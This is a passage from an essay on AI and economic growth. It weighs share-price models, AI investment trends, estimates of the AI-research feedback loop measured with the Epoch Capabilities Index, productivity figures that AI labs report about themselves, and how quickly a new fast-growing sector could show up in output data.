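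Under the model, share prices imply a chance of about 4% a year of another jump in productivity after 2030. The expected long-run growth rate is about 7%, which would double output every ten years. That rate is an average over rare events. A 4% chance of multiplying productivity by 2.7 raises it by about 7% a year on average, but in about 24 years out of 25 there is no jump.

Wachter and Wachter's model also weakens the argument that low interest rates suggest markets don't expect fast growth. By Hanson's rule, investors who expect consumption per person to grow by 7% a year demand a return of about 10%. In the model, the return on safe investments rises by only about half a percentage point, because the growth is so uncertain that people also want safe assets, and this demand keeps the interest rate down.

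The main weakness of this method is that companies can be wrong. Telecommunications investment peaked at about 1.5% of American output in the late 1990s, compared with 2.4% for planned AI spending in 2026. A company may also invest because it fears losing customers to a rival, even if the industry as a whole earns too little. The IMF lists a reassessment of AI's profitability among the main risks to growth. On the day it published its forecast, AI-related shares fell across Asia and South Korea's main share index closed 5.5% lower, according to The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026).

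The five companies' investment roughly doubled between 2025 and 2026. If it kept doubling every year, it would exceed all of current American output in less than six years. So by the early 2030s, either investment growth will have slowed sharply or the economy will be growing much faster.

### Feedback in AI research

AI research could accelerate well before the rest of the economy does. Cunningham and colleagues measure AI systems with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests into one score. They ask how much a one-point improvement helps produce the next one.

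Suppose a new AI scores one point higher on the ECI and makes AI research 15% more productive. Research resources and the efficiency of AI algorithms have both been roughly tripling every year, so the model assumes that 15% more research eventually makes algorithms about 15% more efficient. Each 1% gain in efficiency is worth about 0.065 ECI points, so a 15% gain is worth about one more point. The first gain has then led to another of the same size, without any more people or computers. Progress accelerates if a one-point gain raises research productivity by more than 15%, and the effect fades if the increase is smaller.

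The ratio λ/β in Jones's equation measures how strongly research raises efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues set it to 1, which is between Bloom's value of 0.32 for the American economy and the rough estimate of 5 for chips.

They then estimate how much research productivity has risen. Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the AI company Anthropic, scores 16 points above the version from February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI in engineering. Anthropic's staff later estimated that using AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, well below the 15% needed for the feedback to sustain itself. At 9%, one extra point leads to a little over half a point more, then about a third, and so on, so the feedback eventually more than doubles the original gain.

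Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loops are not yet strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, but that they seem to be getting stronger. This is a reasonable judgement, but the inputs are very uncertain, and other plausible assumptions would reverse it:

- If the whole fourfold gain came during the last 8 of the 16 points, it would be 19% per point, which is above the threshold.
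- Another estimate has algorithms becoming ten times as efficient each year instead of three. If research inputs still only tripled, the threshold would fall below 8%.

A survey of technical workers by METR, which tests AI systems, found gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. That would be 2 to 4% per point, even further below the 15% threshold.

The laboratories' own figures suggest rapid change. Cunningham and colleagues cite the following, all of them self-reported:

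| Laboratory | Self-reported measurement | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Staff's estimate of how much AI raises their productivity | About 4 times |
| Anthropic | Lines of code added per engineer per day, 2024 to mid-2026 | About 8 times |
| Anthropic | How often AI made better research decisions than people | From 50% for models of 2025 to 64% in April 2026 |
| OpenAI | Share of research computing spent on running AI to write code, over six months to July 2026 | 100 times |

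None of these figures measures how much faster AI is improving. People can misjudge their own productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Eight times as much code may not be eight times as useful. The hundredfold rise is in an input, and the share must have started at 1% or less because it can't exceed 100%. Still, the laboratories are giving up computing power they could have used for experiments, which is better evidence that they find AI useful than their staff's opinions.

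Shortages of computing power could stop the loop from getting stronger. Better algorithms may help only if companies also train larger models, and more AI researchers may need more computers for their experiments. In August 2025, METR asked forecasters how likely it was that effective computing, which combines hardware with better algorithms, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20% chance, and the median forecaster with a strong record gave it 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. His prediction is about what AI could do, so progress might not accelerate even if he is right.

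A strong loop might also do little for the economy at first. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as making algorithms more efficient, from the broad ones that most jobs require. Progress is likely to be fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics. AI could then quickly get much better at improving AI while its effect on world output stayed small. However, their calculation leaves out the revenue from better AI, which pays for more computers, so the full set of loops is stronger than the one they measured.

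### What slow growth can rule out

Current growth is strong evidence against some forecasts, such as Roodman's hyperbolic curve, whose long-run line rises by more than 7% a year, but it is almost no evidence against others. It is also far below the 19% average annual growth in Christiano's four-year doubling.

Hanson's forecast is much harder to test this way. In his sum of exponentials, a new mode can grow extremely fast while it is still too small to affect the total. From a thousandth of world output, it takes about ten doublings to match the rest of the economy:

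| Doubling time of the new mode | Time from a thousandth of output to half |
|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 20 weeks |
| 1 month | 10 months |
| 1 year | 10 years |

The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) appears twice a year, so a growth mode that doubled every two weeks could go from undetectable to dominant between two editions. Under Hanson's preferred CES model, there would be more time to notice the transition. If it were as gradual as the industrial one, relative to its own doubling time, the new mode's weight in total growth would take a little over two and a half years to rise from 10% to 90%. Growth of 3.1% this year is compatible with either a sudden or a more gradual transition.

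An automated sector that doubles every year would give much more warning, because it would take more than six years to grow from 1% of output to half. While such a sector is still below 1%, it could reach half of output within six years only if its growth sped up.

The earliest evidence of faster growth would have to come from inside AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues ask these companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide their research spending, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. They found almost no public data on how much the companies spend running AI for their own research.
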